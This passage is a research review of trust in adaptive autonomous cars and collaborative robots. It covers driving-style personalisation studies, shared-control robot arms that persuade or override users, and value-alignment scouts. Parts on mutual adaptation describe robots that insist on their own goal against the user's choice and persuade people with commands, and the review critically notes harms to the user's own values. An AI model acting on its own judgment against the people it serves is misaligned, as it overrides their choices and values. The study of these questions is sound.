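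Basu, Yang and colleagues tested the assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), with 15 students in a simple simulator made up of a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course of expressway and city roads. In a later session they rode as passengers through some of the same manoeuvres in four styles: their own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that were the same for everyone. They didn't know that one of the styles was their own. Some people in a pilot had recognised their own driving, so the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to disguise it.

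The researchers gave each style a defensiveness score, an average of measures such as headway, braking distance and speed in turns. Overall, people preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). The statistical test treated about 60 comparisons from 15 people as independent, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests. Nine people preferred a different style from their own in at least one of the four tests, while the other six preferred their own in all four.

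People's preferences also depended on the manoeuvre. They clearly preferred more caution when a slow car forced a lane change while another car approached fast in the next lane. In another lane-change test, several people had driven even more cautiously than the defensive car, and the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving.

In each test, between 80% and 93% of people preferred the driving style they thought was closest to their own, and the defensiveness scores of the preferred style and the believed style had a correlation of 0.86. But between 46% and 67% misidentified their own style, and the correlation between believed and actual defensiveness was only 0.40. One participant said a car had left more room than they would have, although the car was replaying that participant's own driving.

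Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The data would look much the same if people picked the style they liked and then assumed it was their own. Either way, a designer may learn more about what people want by asking them to describe their driving than by recording it.

Basu and colleagues asked about comfort, safety and everyday preference, but not trust. Haselberger and colleagues measured trust, using a more realistic simulator that moved with the car. Their 32 participants, aged 21 to 61, rode along rural roads in two kinds of weather and four driving styles, one of which mimicked their own. They preferred a more passive style, and the researchers could not confirm that people like a car to drive as they do. Another ten people dropped out with motion sickness. They might well have had the strongest preference for gentle driving, so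 the study may understate that preference.

*The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust*, an online study from 2023, suggests that a careful car is a safe default. Both careful and aggressive drivers trusted careful cars more than aggressive ones. The two groups trusted a careful car equally, but aggressive drivers trusted an aggressive car more than careful drivers did. In the search-mission simulation, by contrast, a cautious robot lost the trust of hurried players. *Should my vehicle drive as I do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017) also found that the great majority preferred some styles, although many people liked their own style in some situations.

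### Why copying can teach the car the wrong profile

A car that copies its owner estimates the weights behind the owner's driving, but the owner may want the car to use different ones. Collecting more driving data won't make the owner like the copy any more, because it only makes the copy more accurate.

People may want a car to drive differently from how they drive themselves, even if their values stay the same. In an invented example, a woman gives safety a weight of 0.7 and time a weight of 0.3. A dangerous moment and the delay from hanging back each lose her ten points before weighting. When she is driving, she thinks a short gap has a 0.3 chance of leading to a dangerous moment. The short gap loses her 2.1 points on average and hanging back loses her 3, so she drives close. As a passenger, she can't tell whether the car has noticed the brake lights ahead, and she puts the chance at 0.5.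 The short gap now loses her 3.5 points on average, so she wants the car to hang back. A car that had learned her weights perfectly would still follow too closely for her if it used the estimate of danger she makes when driving.

If this explains much of the gap, people should accept faster driving as they come to trust the car. In *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?*, an experiment with 36 people, Lee, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that those who trusted the automated car more also favoured more aggressive driving. That result fits the explanation, but people who enjoy fast driving may be more trusting to begin with.

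The mistake would be harder to correct in a car than in an adviser, which can learn from the person's choice after every piece of advice. A car that learns from manual driving and then takes over has no further choices to learn from unless the passenger intervenes.

### Starting from a copy and changing it

Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, built a system that can copy a person's driving and then make the copy more or less aggressive. A neural network condenses each person's style into three numbers. These set the speed, the following distance and the timing of lane changes, while conventional controllers drive the car within safety limits. The researchers trained the network on 30 people's driving and their answers to a questionnaire about aggressive driving, which let them find how the three numbers change as people describe themselves as more aggressive.

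They then tested it with 24 new people in a simulator with a moving platform. Each person drove for about ten minutes on a two-lane highway with light traffic, then rode in a copy of their own style, a version that was 15 points more aggressive on the questionnaire's scale, and one that was 15 points less aggressive. A fourth version kept the same aggression but changed other habits. The copy reproduced people's speed with 94% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81%.

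More than a quarter of people preferred the cautious version to the copy, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive version to the copy. Conscientious people tended to trust the cautious version more than the copy, with a correlation of 0.62 between conscientiousness and the difference in trust. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to trust the aggressive version more than the copy. Schrum and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier work, in which aggressive drivers had an especially strong preference for defensive cars. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that their study included only light traffic, where fast driving may feel less dangerous.

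Their analysis was exploratory, and one of its results looks doubtful. They report that people trusted a car more when its driving seemed similar to their own, with a correlation of 0.16 and a p-value of 0.001. A correlation that weak across 96 ratings would normally have a p-value of about 0.12, so at least one of the published figures is probably wrong.

The study also can't show whether personalisation beats a fixed cautious style, because the cautious version was different for each person. A fast driver's cautious version could be faster than the version that copied a slow driver's style. But the study does suggest that a car could use its owner's manual driving as a starting point, driving somewhat more cautiously than the owner at first and then adjusting as the owner reacts.

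### Learning from corrections during the ride

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, describe a system that learns from what drivers do while the automation is running. It controls only the car's speed, and the driver can press either pedal at any time or change the set speed. This avoids much of the problem with copying how a person drives, because the driver is correcting the car's speed rather than demonstrating how to drive.

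The system adjusts its speed at particular places on a route, because earlier research had found that drivers consistently intervene at a few specific curves, not at all similar ones. After each drive, it changes the planned speed in three steps:

1. It extends the correction backwards along the road, because people react late. If the driver pressed the pedal over 40 metres, the change would start 20 metres earlier, with less extension near sharp bends.
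2. It averages the driver's speed with its own, because people tend to overreact.
3. It smooths the result and uses it as the new plan for the next drive.

Suppose the car takes a stretch of road at 80 km/h and the driver speeds it up to 100. The car plans 90 for the next drive. If the driver is happy with 90, the car stops adjusting, but if the driver speeds it up to 100 again, the car plans 95 for the drive after that. The car can therefore settle on a speed that the driver never demonstrated.

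In a simulator study with 43 people, the adaptive system significantly increased satisfaction and reduced the number of interventions compared with the standard one. The satisfaction result matters more, because a car that has learned from a driver's corrections should need fewer of them almost by design.

This is a gain over a fairly cautious standard system, which never exceeds the speed limit, slows down before a lower limit begins and speeds up only after passing the sign for a higher one. But being satisfied with a car doesn't necessarily mean trusting it, and all the participants regularly used driver assistance. People who are nervous about automation might react differently to a car that changes its speed from one day to the next.

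The method also treats a lack of intervention as approval, so it keeps the planned speed even though the driver may only be tolerating it or may not have noticed it. The search-mission robot has a similar problem, because it learns little when a trusting player accepts its advice.

### Other comparisons with fixed cars

*On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) reports that people took over from a real automated car much less often when it adapted to their instructions. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, adjusted the car's controllers. When the instructions were direct, people took over on 5.56% of trips with the adaptive system and 19.44% with the default settings. When the instructions were indirect, the figures were 8.33% and 36.11%.

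These percentages match 2, 7, 3 and 13 takeovers in 36 trips, so the result may rest on few events. The default car is also a weak baseline, because its settings stayed the same whatever people asked for. Someone who has just asked for a gentler ride has good reason to take over when nothing changes. The experiment shows that a car can usefully follow instructions, which is different from learning a person's values unprompted.

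In *Toward Adaptive Driving Styles for Automated Driving with Users' Trust and Preferences*, Natarajan, Akash and Misu (2022) considered adapting to trust and preferences together. Akash and Misu then worked with Lee and colleagues on the 2023 experiment, which separated the two. One mode adapted to people's trust at each road event, another to their preferred driving style, and other drives used a fixed style. The car controlled speed and steering, but drivers could take over.

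People preferred the mode that adapted to their trust, and took over less often with it than with either of the others. This fits poorly with the idea that matching preferences is what earns trust, because people took over more often with the mode designed to match them. Perhaps a person's trust at a given moment reflects how safe they feel then, while a general preference for brisk driving does not. Fewer takeovers are not always good, though. Lee and colleagues point out that misplaced trust could make partly automated cars less safe, because their drivers sometimes need to step in.

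Some studies have also found no benefit from personalisation. *Designing The Drive* (2025), a review, describes a simulator experiment in which people rated the comfort of a standard automated car at 4.6 and a personalised one at 5.0, with no reliable difference. Basu and colleagues and Haselberger and colleagues likewise found no advantage in copying the person's driving over using a more cautious style. Schwager and colleagues did find an advantage for a car that learns from corrections, but in satisfaction rather than trust. The evidence that an adaptive car gains more trust than a well-chosen cautious one is still weak.

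A fixed style can also be too hesitant. *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles under Distinct Driving Styles* found that aggressive and hesitant driving produced different patterns in trust ratings, brain activity and attention, and it interprets these patterns as evidence that the two styles lead to distrust in different ways. So a designer can't rely on making the car more cautious to win everyone's trust.

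### Finding out what the passenger wants

The studies disagree partly because people's preferences change along the route. Lee and colleagues found that people preferred more aggressive driving at events involving pedestrians than at events involving other traffic. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues, 2022) found that preferences were related to the driving scenario, the car's current aggressiveness and whether the person pressed the brake. A car that used a single caution weight for each person would miss much of this variation.

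Zheng and colleagues propose that a car combine several kinds of signal to try to read the passenger's reactions. The face alone is probably not enough, since *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports a negative result. A simpler approach is to let people set the driving style themselves. *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) cites earlier work in which people with a clear set of controls settled on stable preferences.

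*Drive My Way* (2026) describes a driving model that combines long-term preferences with short-term instructions. People who watched video clips of its conservative, neutral and aggressive driving judged that it matched the intended style better than two other systems did. Recognising a driving style on video doesn't show whether viewers would trust the car as passengers.

A car may predict a passenger's preferences well even when its model of the reasons for them is wrong. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a learning controller on invented passengers. One of them, Alice, reacted only to speed, and the controller correctly gave speed between 87% and 98% of the total weight. For another, Bob, the learned weights did not match the preferences the researchers had given him. Acceleration also affects motion sickness, so different combinations of weights could explain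 the same reactions. A controller with the wrong weights might suit Bob on familiar roads but misjudge his preferences on a road where acceleration and sickness are related differently.

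## Complying, insisting or persuading in shared control of a robot arm

The driving studies mostly treated the passenger's preferred style as the right one for the car. But a robot sometimes has information the person lacks. For example, someone with limited use of their arms who steers a robot arm with a joystick may guide it towards a grip that will slip. Roboticists call this arrangement shared autonomy, because the person steers and the robot assists. The robot can help with the grip the person has chosen, or move towards a better one.

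*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) compared three policies for sharing control of a robot arm. Participants used a joystick to direct the arm towards one of two bottles on a table, and the robot's reward function rated the other bottle as the better one to take first. The compliant robot worked out from the joystick which bottle the person wanted and helped them reach it. The fixed robot ignored the joystick and always went to the better bottle. The third robot estimated how willing the person was to change their mind, then either guided them to the better bottle or gave way. The researchers call this mutual adaptation, because either partner may adapt to the other.

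Like the adaptive learner in the search mission, the compliant robot adopts the person's goal. The mutually adaptive robot keeps its own view of which bottle is better and learns how the person reacts to disagreement.

### How the robot estimates willingness to change

The robot predicts the person's reaction with the bounded-memory adaptation model, which Nikolaidis and colleagues introduced in 2016. It assumes that people have too little time to reason about everything that has happened so far, so they react only to the last few moves. Each step works as follows:

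1. The person looks at the robot's last $k$ moves and judges which bottle it is heading for.
2. If that is also the person's bottle, the person carries on.
3. If it is the other bottle, the person switches to the robot's goal with probability $\alpha$ and sticks to their own with probability $1-\alpha$.

The number $\alpha$ is the person's adaptability. Someone with an adaptability of 0 never switches, and someone with an adaptability of 1 switches at the first disagreement. In the model, this number stays the same throughout the task.

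The robot can't observe adaptability, so it spreads its belief over five possible values and updates that belief by Bayes' rule after each disagreement:

$$\text{new belief}(\alpha) \propto \begin{cases} \alpha \times \text{old belief}(\alpha) & \text{if the person switches} \\ (1-\alpha) \times \text{old belief}(\alpha) & \text{if the person insists} \end{cases}$$

The table shows one update for a robot that starts by treating all five values as equally likely.

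| Adaptability | Belief at the start | After the person insists once | After the person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Average estimate | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The real calculation is harder because people overshoot with a joystick or push it the wrong way, and a move straight ahead could lead to either bottle. The robot therefore estimates the person's current goal and their adaptability together. Nikolaidis and colleagues use a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a version of the method from the search mission. In this version, the robot can see some parts of the situation, such as the position of the arm, but has to estimate others.

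### How the robot decides whether to give way

In the joystick study, the robot earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other. It lost 0.32 points for each move on which its goal differed from the person's. Without this penalty, it would always ignore the person, because only the robot's movements change where the arm ends up.

The penalty represents the damage that disagreement does to trust. Nikolaidis and colleagues chose its size themselves. Unlike the search-mission robot, this robot keeps no estimate of the person's trust.

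Here is a simplified example with the same rewards. Two users want the left bottle, but the right one is better, and the arm is six moves from either. Suppose that every move makes both partners' goals obvious, that the robot can change direction without losing time, and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

The robot's first estimate of the user's adaptability is 0.5. If it moves right once, it loses 0.32 points for the disagreement but has an even chance of persuading the user, which is worth one point. The expected gain of 0.5 points exceeds the loss, so the robot moves right.

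The stubborn user keeps pushing left, and the robot's estimate falls to 0.25. A second attempt would again lose 0.32 points, now for a one-in-four chance of gaining one point. The robot could also go right whatever the user does. That would secure the extra point but lead to about 3.4 more disagreements on average, which would lose 1.10 points. Neither option is worth it, so the robot gives way and takes the left bottle, for a total of 9.68. The adaptable user turns the joystick to the right after the first move, and the user and robot reach the better bottle, for a total of 10.68.

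A compliant robot would score 10 with both users. A fixed robot would score 10.68 with the adaptable user but only 9.08 with the stubborn one, who would disagree with all six moves. Compared with compliance, mutual adaptation therefore loses a little with stubborn people but gains more with adaptable ones.

The robot's behaviour depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for each disagreement were 0.2 in this example, the robot would never give way, and if it were 0.6, the robot would never try to change the user's mind. A designer has to decide how much disagreement an extra point is worth, and the model provides no basis for that decision.

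The robot can also reduce the disagreement penalty when testing people by moving straight ahead. The penalty is half as large if the person can't tell which bottle the robot is heading for. In an example from *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), the robot starts this way and watches whether the user keeps pushing to the left.

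This caution can leave stubborn users without the bottle they want. When Nikolaidis and colleagues simulated completely stubborn users, the average reward was slightly above 10, so this happened to some of them. Those users had moved straight ahead at first, and by the time the robot recognised them as stubborn, the arm was already close to the better bottle.

### The measured trade-off between trust and performance

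Each of the 51 participants worked with only one of the three robots. They practised with the joystick and chose which bottle to take first. The researchers then made the other bottle the better one. After doing the task three times, participants rated two statements, one of which was that the robot was trustworthy, to measure their trust on a five-point scale.

Of the 17 people with the compliant robot, 15 took their preferred bottle every time. Of the 16 people with the mutually adaptive robot, 12 went to the better bottle at least once and nine did so in the last trial. The fixed robot took the other 18 people to the better bottle every time. In the last trial, average reward was therefore 11 with the fixed robot, 10.56 with the mutually adaptive one and at most 10.12 with the compliant one. Over all three trials, the differences in reward between the fixed and mutually adaptive robots,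 and between the mutually adaptive and compliant robots, were statistically significant.

Participants trusted the compliant robot most and the fixed robot least, the reverse of their order on performance. The mutually adaptive robot's trust rating averaged 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than the fixed robot's and not significantly lower than the compliant robot's. On these figures, mutual adaptation achieved about half of the possible performance gain with little or no loss of trust.

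The claim about trust is less secure than it sounds. The groups had 16 and 17 people, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of half a point between the mutually adaptive and compliant robots. Trust in the fixed robot may also have been lower for reasons unrelated to its insistence. Nikolaidis and colleagues told people in the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they describe no such warning for the fixed group, so some people in that group may have thought the joystick was broken.

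The performance result is partly true by definition. One bottle was better only according to the robot's reward function, so nobody saw the compliant robot drop anything or the fixed robot prevent an accident. If people could see that the robot's choice worked better, they might forgive it for insisting, and might trust a compliant robot less after it helped them make a mess. The experiment measures how insisting affects trust when people never see the benefit, so it may exaggerate the trade-off between performance and trust.

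### Carrying a table and crossing a hallway

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, studied a task in which a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. Neither could simply overrule the other, because the table did not move if they turned it in opposite directions. The better arrangement had the robot facing the door, so that its sensor could detect the exit. The researchers encouraged participants to prefer the opposite arrangement by telling them the table was already turned slightly that way, and left out anyone who still chose the robot's arrangement. People took part online, clicking buttons and watching videos of the result.

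The 69 participants worked with a fixed robot, a mutually adaptive robot or a robot that learned their preference by swapping roles with them. With mutual adaptation, 57% of people adopted the robot's arrangement, compared with 26% with role-swapping. People rated the mutually adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). A further test showed that its trust ratings were at most half a point below those of the role-swapping robot. The joystick study did not include such a test, so this study is better evidence that a robot can guide people without losing much of their trust.

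In a pilot with 30 people, the robot's model assumed that people react only to the last move. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching plans at the same moment, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other on a narrow pavement. When the person returned to their original plan, the robot mistook this for adaptability. Basing the model on the last three moves solved the problem. In the joystick study one move was enough, so a designer would have to test how many moves each task needs.

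Nikolaidis and colleagues also expected a robot that had given way to have more influence later, because people would trust it more. They had 43 people carry the table twice, erased the robot's estimate of their adaptability, and had them carry it twice more. People who had got their way did trust the robot more afterwards, but only 13% of them switched to its arrangement in the second half. Those who got their way had also become more confident in their own ability, which probably made them less willing to change a plan that had worked. At the start of the experiment, people who trusted the robot more and themselves less were the most likely to switch.

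Some people also learned that insisting works. In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. 79% of those who had insisted on their own way with the table insisted again in the hallway, while only 50% of those who had adapted to the robot adapted again. Several participants said they expected the robot to give way because it had done so before. However, the link between the two tasks was weak, explaining only about 12% of the variation in who adapted.

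A more recent experiment suggests that this problem grows when the robot and the person compete. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, 30 people drove in a simulator while an automated car repeatedly tried to merge into their lane, 20 times with each of three controllers. The first controller yielded predictably, and drivers increasingly exploited it. The second was designed to be unpredictable, which made drivers more careful and more likely to let it in. The third was accommodating at first, but became unpredictable if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

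The third controller held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one, but people were less comfortable with this compromise than with mutual adaptation in 2017. On a seven-point scale, median trust was 5 for the accommodating car, 3 for the one that switched and 2 for the unpredictable one. Perhaps drivers minded more because the car was competing with them for road space, whereas the robot arm was helping the person with a shared task. The car also influenced people by being unpredictable, while the arm did so by showing them its goal.

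### Saying what to do and saying why

A robot that can speak has options besides pushing in the opposite direction. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, added speech to the table-carrying robot and tested it online with 151 people. The robot separately estimated how likely a person was to follow a spoken command and to follow its movements. If neither worked, it gave way as before.

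| What the robot could say | People who switched to its arrangement | Trust compared with the silent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% | Not shown to be equivalent |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% | Equivalent, within half a point |

The command persuaded everyone without measurably lowering trust. Participants often came up with a reason for it themselves, such as that the robot needed to see the doorway. The robot's claim to know best did not persuade significantly more people than saying nothing did, and several people doubted it. The researchers then dropped "I think" from the claim to make it more confident and tested it with 52 more people. It persuaded 90% of them, which was not a significant improvement, and trust stayed about the same.

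Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the robot's claim to know best failed to retain trust. That is slightly too strong, because a failed test of equivalence does not show that trust fell. Their explanation is still plausible. Participants could not check whether the robot knew best, whereas drivers in an earlier study could see the obstacle their car gave as its reason for braking. The researchers suggest that the robot might do better by giving a specific reason, such as that its camera can't see the door, but they did not test this.

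The experiment was designed so that the robot was right, but people followed its command without any way of checking that it was good advice. Worryingly, a robot that was wrong about the table would probably have persuaded most of them too.

Sometimes a robot and a person seem to disagree only because the robot has misread the person's joystick input. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested this with 25 people who shared control of a robot in two tasks. When the robot showed or announced the goal it had inferred, that goal matched the person's more closely and people made fewer corrections. Showing the probability the robot assigned to each possible goal did not consistently improve the match or raise trust. If a robot is designed to contradict people, checking the inferred goal first would avoid some needless disagreements.

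### Extensions since 2017

There appears to be no independent replication of the joystick comparison. The closest thing to a replication is that 47% to 60% of participants switched to the silent robot's plan in each of Nikolaidis and colleagues' experiments. But the same group ran all of these experiments, and most of them used online videos.

In *Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction*, Ajmera and Javed (2019) proposed using the model in a web interface for a mobile robot, which would suggest a route around an obstacle and give way if the user insisted on another. They had not finished building it or tested it with users.

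*Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) drops the assumption that a person's willingness to adapt stays constant. Its robot estimates how stubborn the person is, which can change as the two carry an object. To fit the model, the researchers showed people videos of a robot leading the way and asked whether they wanted to stop following it and take another path. They evaluated the team's performance only in simulation, so people have not yet tried the improved robot.

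### When the disagreement is about values

In all of Nikolaidis and colleagues' experiments, one goal is better and the robot has that information. But in the search mission, neither the weight the player gives to health nor the weight the robot gives to it is more correct, so improving performance by guiding someone means something different there.

In their overview, Nikolaidis and colleagues say that a robot follows a person when it maximises the person's reward function, and guides the person when it maximises its own, different one. They justify guiding by saying that a robot may have information the person lacks, but a person can lack information and still want the same thing as the robot. Someone who reaches for the left bottle because she doesn't know it is too heavy for the arm has the same values as the robot, while someone who knows this and still wants that bottle first has different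 values. The model treats both people alike because it records only whether they switch.

The search mission shows how guidance can go wrong in the second case. At a building with a 50% chance of a threat, a mutually adaptive robot with equal weights would try to persuade the cautious player to go in, even though her own weights favour waiting for the armoured robot. If she gave in, the robot would record better performance, but she would be worse off by her own standard.

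Only a stubborn player would be safe from this, because the robot gives way to people who refuse to change. Adaptability measures whether people switch, which they may do because they agree, defer to the robot or don't care enough to argue. The robot would treat two equally cautious players differently if one disliked conflict.

The trust results may not carry over to choices people care about either. Participants in the joystick study chose between two symmetrically placed bottles, so they had little reason to care which came first. In the hallway experiment, some people refused to move because they thought it was correct to walk on the right, which suggests that people hold out longer when their reason matters to them. A robot that argues against a preference like that might lose more trust than the robots in these experiments did.

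It might also gain nothing in return. In Smith and Zhang's 2025 experiment, from the proceedings edited by Alon and colleagues, the robot that suited the person's attitude to risk did better on both performance and trust, so there was no trade-off between them. The joystick study had a trade-off because pleasing the person meant taking the worse bottle.

Real disagreements often mix facts and values. A doctor's software may be right that a treatment is more effective, while the patient cares more about its side effects. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes a similar tension in AI systems that help people make decisions. A system that agrees with people may build trust but reinforce poor decisions, while one that specialises in correcting errors can improve those decisions. The paper proposes training one model for each purpose and choosing between them case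 by case. This helps if the system can recognise an error, which is harder when a person's choice is unusual only because they have unusual priorities.

A robot arm could handle the mixed case by letting the person check the relevant fact, for instance by lifting the heavy bottle slightly so that they see the arm struggle. If they still want that bottle, ignorance no longer explains the choice, and the case for giving way is much stronger. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot also gives way at that point, but only because it predicts that further argument will fail. The distinction between ignorance and preference would also matter for the middle ground that Bhat and colleagues suggested for extremely cautious players, who may understand the odds well and still want protection.

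## Robots that show the person which values they hold or have learned

People can infer a robot arm's goal from the direction it moves, but its priorities are harder to see. In the search-mission experiments, players saw only the robot's advice and the results, so they had to guess the weights behind the advice. A robot could instead tell people which values it is using, or what it has learned about theirs.

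Showing a person the robot's values should not affect her trust if trust depends only on how the robot's advice turns out, as in Bhat and colleagues' model. But if people also trust a robot for seeming to share their values, the display could raise trust without any change in what the robot does. It could also help build trust indirectly, because a person who sees that the robot has misjudged her values can correct it.

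### Scouts that learn from a yes or a no

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, built a team of robots that explain themselves while learning a person's weights. By "bidirectional" they mean that the robots' estimate of those weights should improve together with the person's understanding of the robots' current estimate.

The researchers tested this in a computer game in which a human commander guides three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts have to find a safe path to the far corner, and on the way they can save time, investigate suspicious devices that may be bombs, explore more of the map or collect gold. Each commander was assigned one of seven sets of weights for these four goals, most with one dominant goal. The scouts weren't given the weights and started with a weight of 0.25 for each goal.

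Each round worked as follows:

1. Each scout proposed the route that looked best under the team's current estimate of the weights.
2. The commander accepted or rejected each of the three proposals.
3. The scouts updated their estimate from the answers.
4. They then moved, following the accepted routes as far as possible and replacing the rejected ones with new plans.

The scouts had only one chance per round to make proposals, so the commander couldn't steer them by rejecting routes until the right one came up. They also never proposed a route just to learn from the answer, because Yuan and colleagues reasoned that the most informative question is usually the one the robots are least sure about, and that asking it would make them look unreliable.

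The first part of the update resembles the search mission. The chance that the commander accepts a route is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\,(w \cdot d)}}$$

Here $d$ lists how much the route would add to or take from each goal, and $w \cdot d$ is the sum of those amounts, each multiplied by its weight. As before, $\kappa$ sets how consistently the person picks the better option. After each answer, the scouts shift their weights in the direction that makes that answer more likely.

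Suppose that only exploration and time count, and that a scout proposes a detour that gains two points of exploration and loses one point of time. The scouts give both goals a weight of 0.5, so with $\kappa$ at 1 they predict a 0.62 probability that the commander will accept. With a learning rate of 0.1, their estimate of her exploration weight rises from 0.50 to 0.56 if she accepts. If she rejects the detour, the estimate changes more, falling to 0.41, because they predicted that rejection was less likely.

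The second part of the update assumes that the commander is trying to teach the scouts. Suppose her true exploration weight is 0.36. The detour is worth 0.08 points to her, so she should narrowly accept it if she considers only this proposal. But accepting it would move the scouts' estimate away from 0.36, and rejecting it would move the estimate closer. If she wants better proposals later, she should reject the detour even though she slightly likes it.

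The scouts allow for this by comparing her answer with the others she could have given. They then move their estimate further, towards values that would make her answer a good lesson. In the example, this could take the estimate from 0.41 to 0.34, depending on how strongly they expect her to be teaching. The extra step does harm if she isn't teaching. If her true weight were 0.55 and she had rejected the detour by mistake, the step would move the estimate further from 0.55.

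### Better understanding without a measured gain in trust

Yuan and colleagues analysed data from 135 students in three groups of 45. The scouts learned the same way in every group, and only the information on the commander's screen differed. The third column compares the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking.

| Group | What the commander saw | Rank correlation | Average playing time |
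|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | The proposed route | 0.2 | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | The route and one sentence on its main benefit | 0.4 | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | Also its costs, and how the scouts' weights were changing | 0.5 | 32.3 minutes |

The measure, Kendall's rank correlation, is 1 if every pair of goals is in the right order and 0 if the ranking is no better than chance. Ignoring ties, 0.5 means that three out of four pairs are in the right order, and 0.2 means that three out of five are. So even the best group's scouts had learned only a rough ordering.

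Explanations helped the scouts learn, and the advantage appeared within the first quarter of the game. Since the learning method was the same, the commanders must have given more useful answers when they knew what a proposal was for. The full explanation was not significantly better than the brief one here, although it made the game about ten minutes longer. The researchers removed 13 people because their alignment scores were outliers. This is a weakness because excluding people based on the outcome can make differences between groups look clearer than they are.

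The commanders also used sliders to estimate what the scouts currently believed. Those who saw only proposals were no more accurate at the end of the game, after about 15 rounds, than at the start. Those who saw full explanations were the most accurate in the second half. People apparently find it hard to work out a robot's priorities from its proposals alone, at least when it is balancing four goals.

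Every five rounds, Yuan and colleagues asked the commanders how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to do harm. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the commanders with full explanations understood their scouts better and had scouts that better matched their assigned weights.

This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that showing people a robot's values is enough to earn their trust. With 45 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached their destination, so people may have trusted them whatever explanations they gave. The commanders' weights were also assigned, so a commander told to value gold may not mind much if a robot neglects it.

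The study does not show whether adaptation itself helped, because no group worked with scouts whose weights were fixed. The full explanations described changes in the scouts' weights. Describing these changes might reduce the kind of unpredictability that Bhat and Shi suspected in their adaptive robot, but nobody measured whether it did.

A survey of robots that report back what they have learned from a person, held in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, was more favourable, however. It concluded that this reporting can improve people's teaching and increase their trust. More recently, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, criticised the usual approach for treating alignment as a one-way process. In a conference track for speculative ideas, they proposed an agent that also keeps an estimate of the person's trust, expectations and comfort,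 all of which its actions change.

### A person who teaches and a robot that expects it

The teaching commander comes from an idea called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as someone going about a task while the robot watches. The cooperative version treats the two as players in a game with one shared reward:

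$$\text{total reward} = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$$

At each step $t$, the reward $r$ depends on the situation $s_t$, the person's action $a^H_t$, the robot's action $a^R_t$ and the person's values $\theta$, which only the person knows. The discount factor $\gamma$ works as before. The robot has no weights of its own, so it can increase the reward only by finding out what the person wants and helping with it.

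This gives the person a reason to teach. A slightly worse choice now can be worthwhile if it helps the robot act better for the rest of the task, as when the commander rejected the detour. The robot, in turn, has a reason to interpret her choices as teaching. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, the 2016 paper proved that a person who does what would be best if she were acting alone is generally not playing the game as well as possible.

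Solving the game exactly is difficult. The original method has to consider every rule the person might use to turn her values into an action. With two actions and 101 possible health weights, as in the search mission, there are $2^{101}$ such rules, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a shortcut that uses the fact that the person already knows her own values. It makes the problem exponentially smaller and also works for people who don't always choose perfectly. In their solutions to larger problems, the person acted to teach the robot, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she received a higher reward.

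But that person was part of the calculation, so the result shows what people would gain by teaching well, not that they do teach well. Yuan and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this either, because they didn't compare their scouts with a version that took people's answers at face value. It's therefore unclear how much the second step of the update contributed to the scouts' learning.

The game also doesn't model trust. It assumes that the person wants the shared reward and knows how the robot learns, so she never ignores a good robot out of suspicion. A robot designed this way might serve someone very well and still lose her cooperation because she doesn't know it is learning from her.

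### When the person can't see what the robot believes

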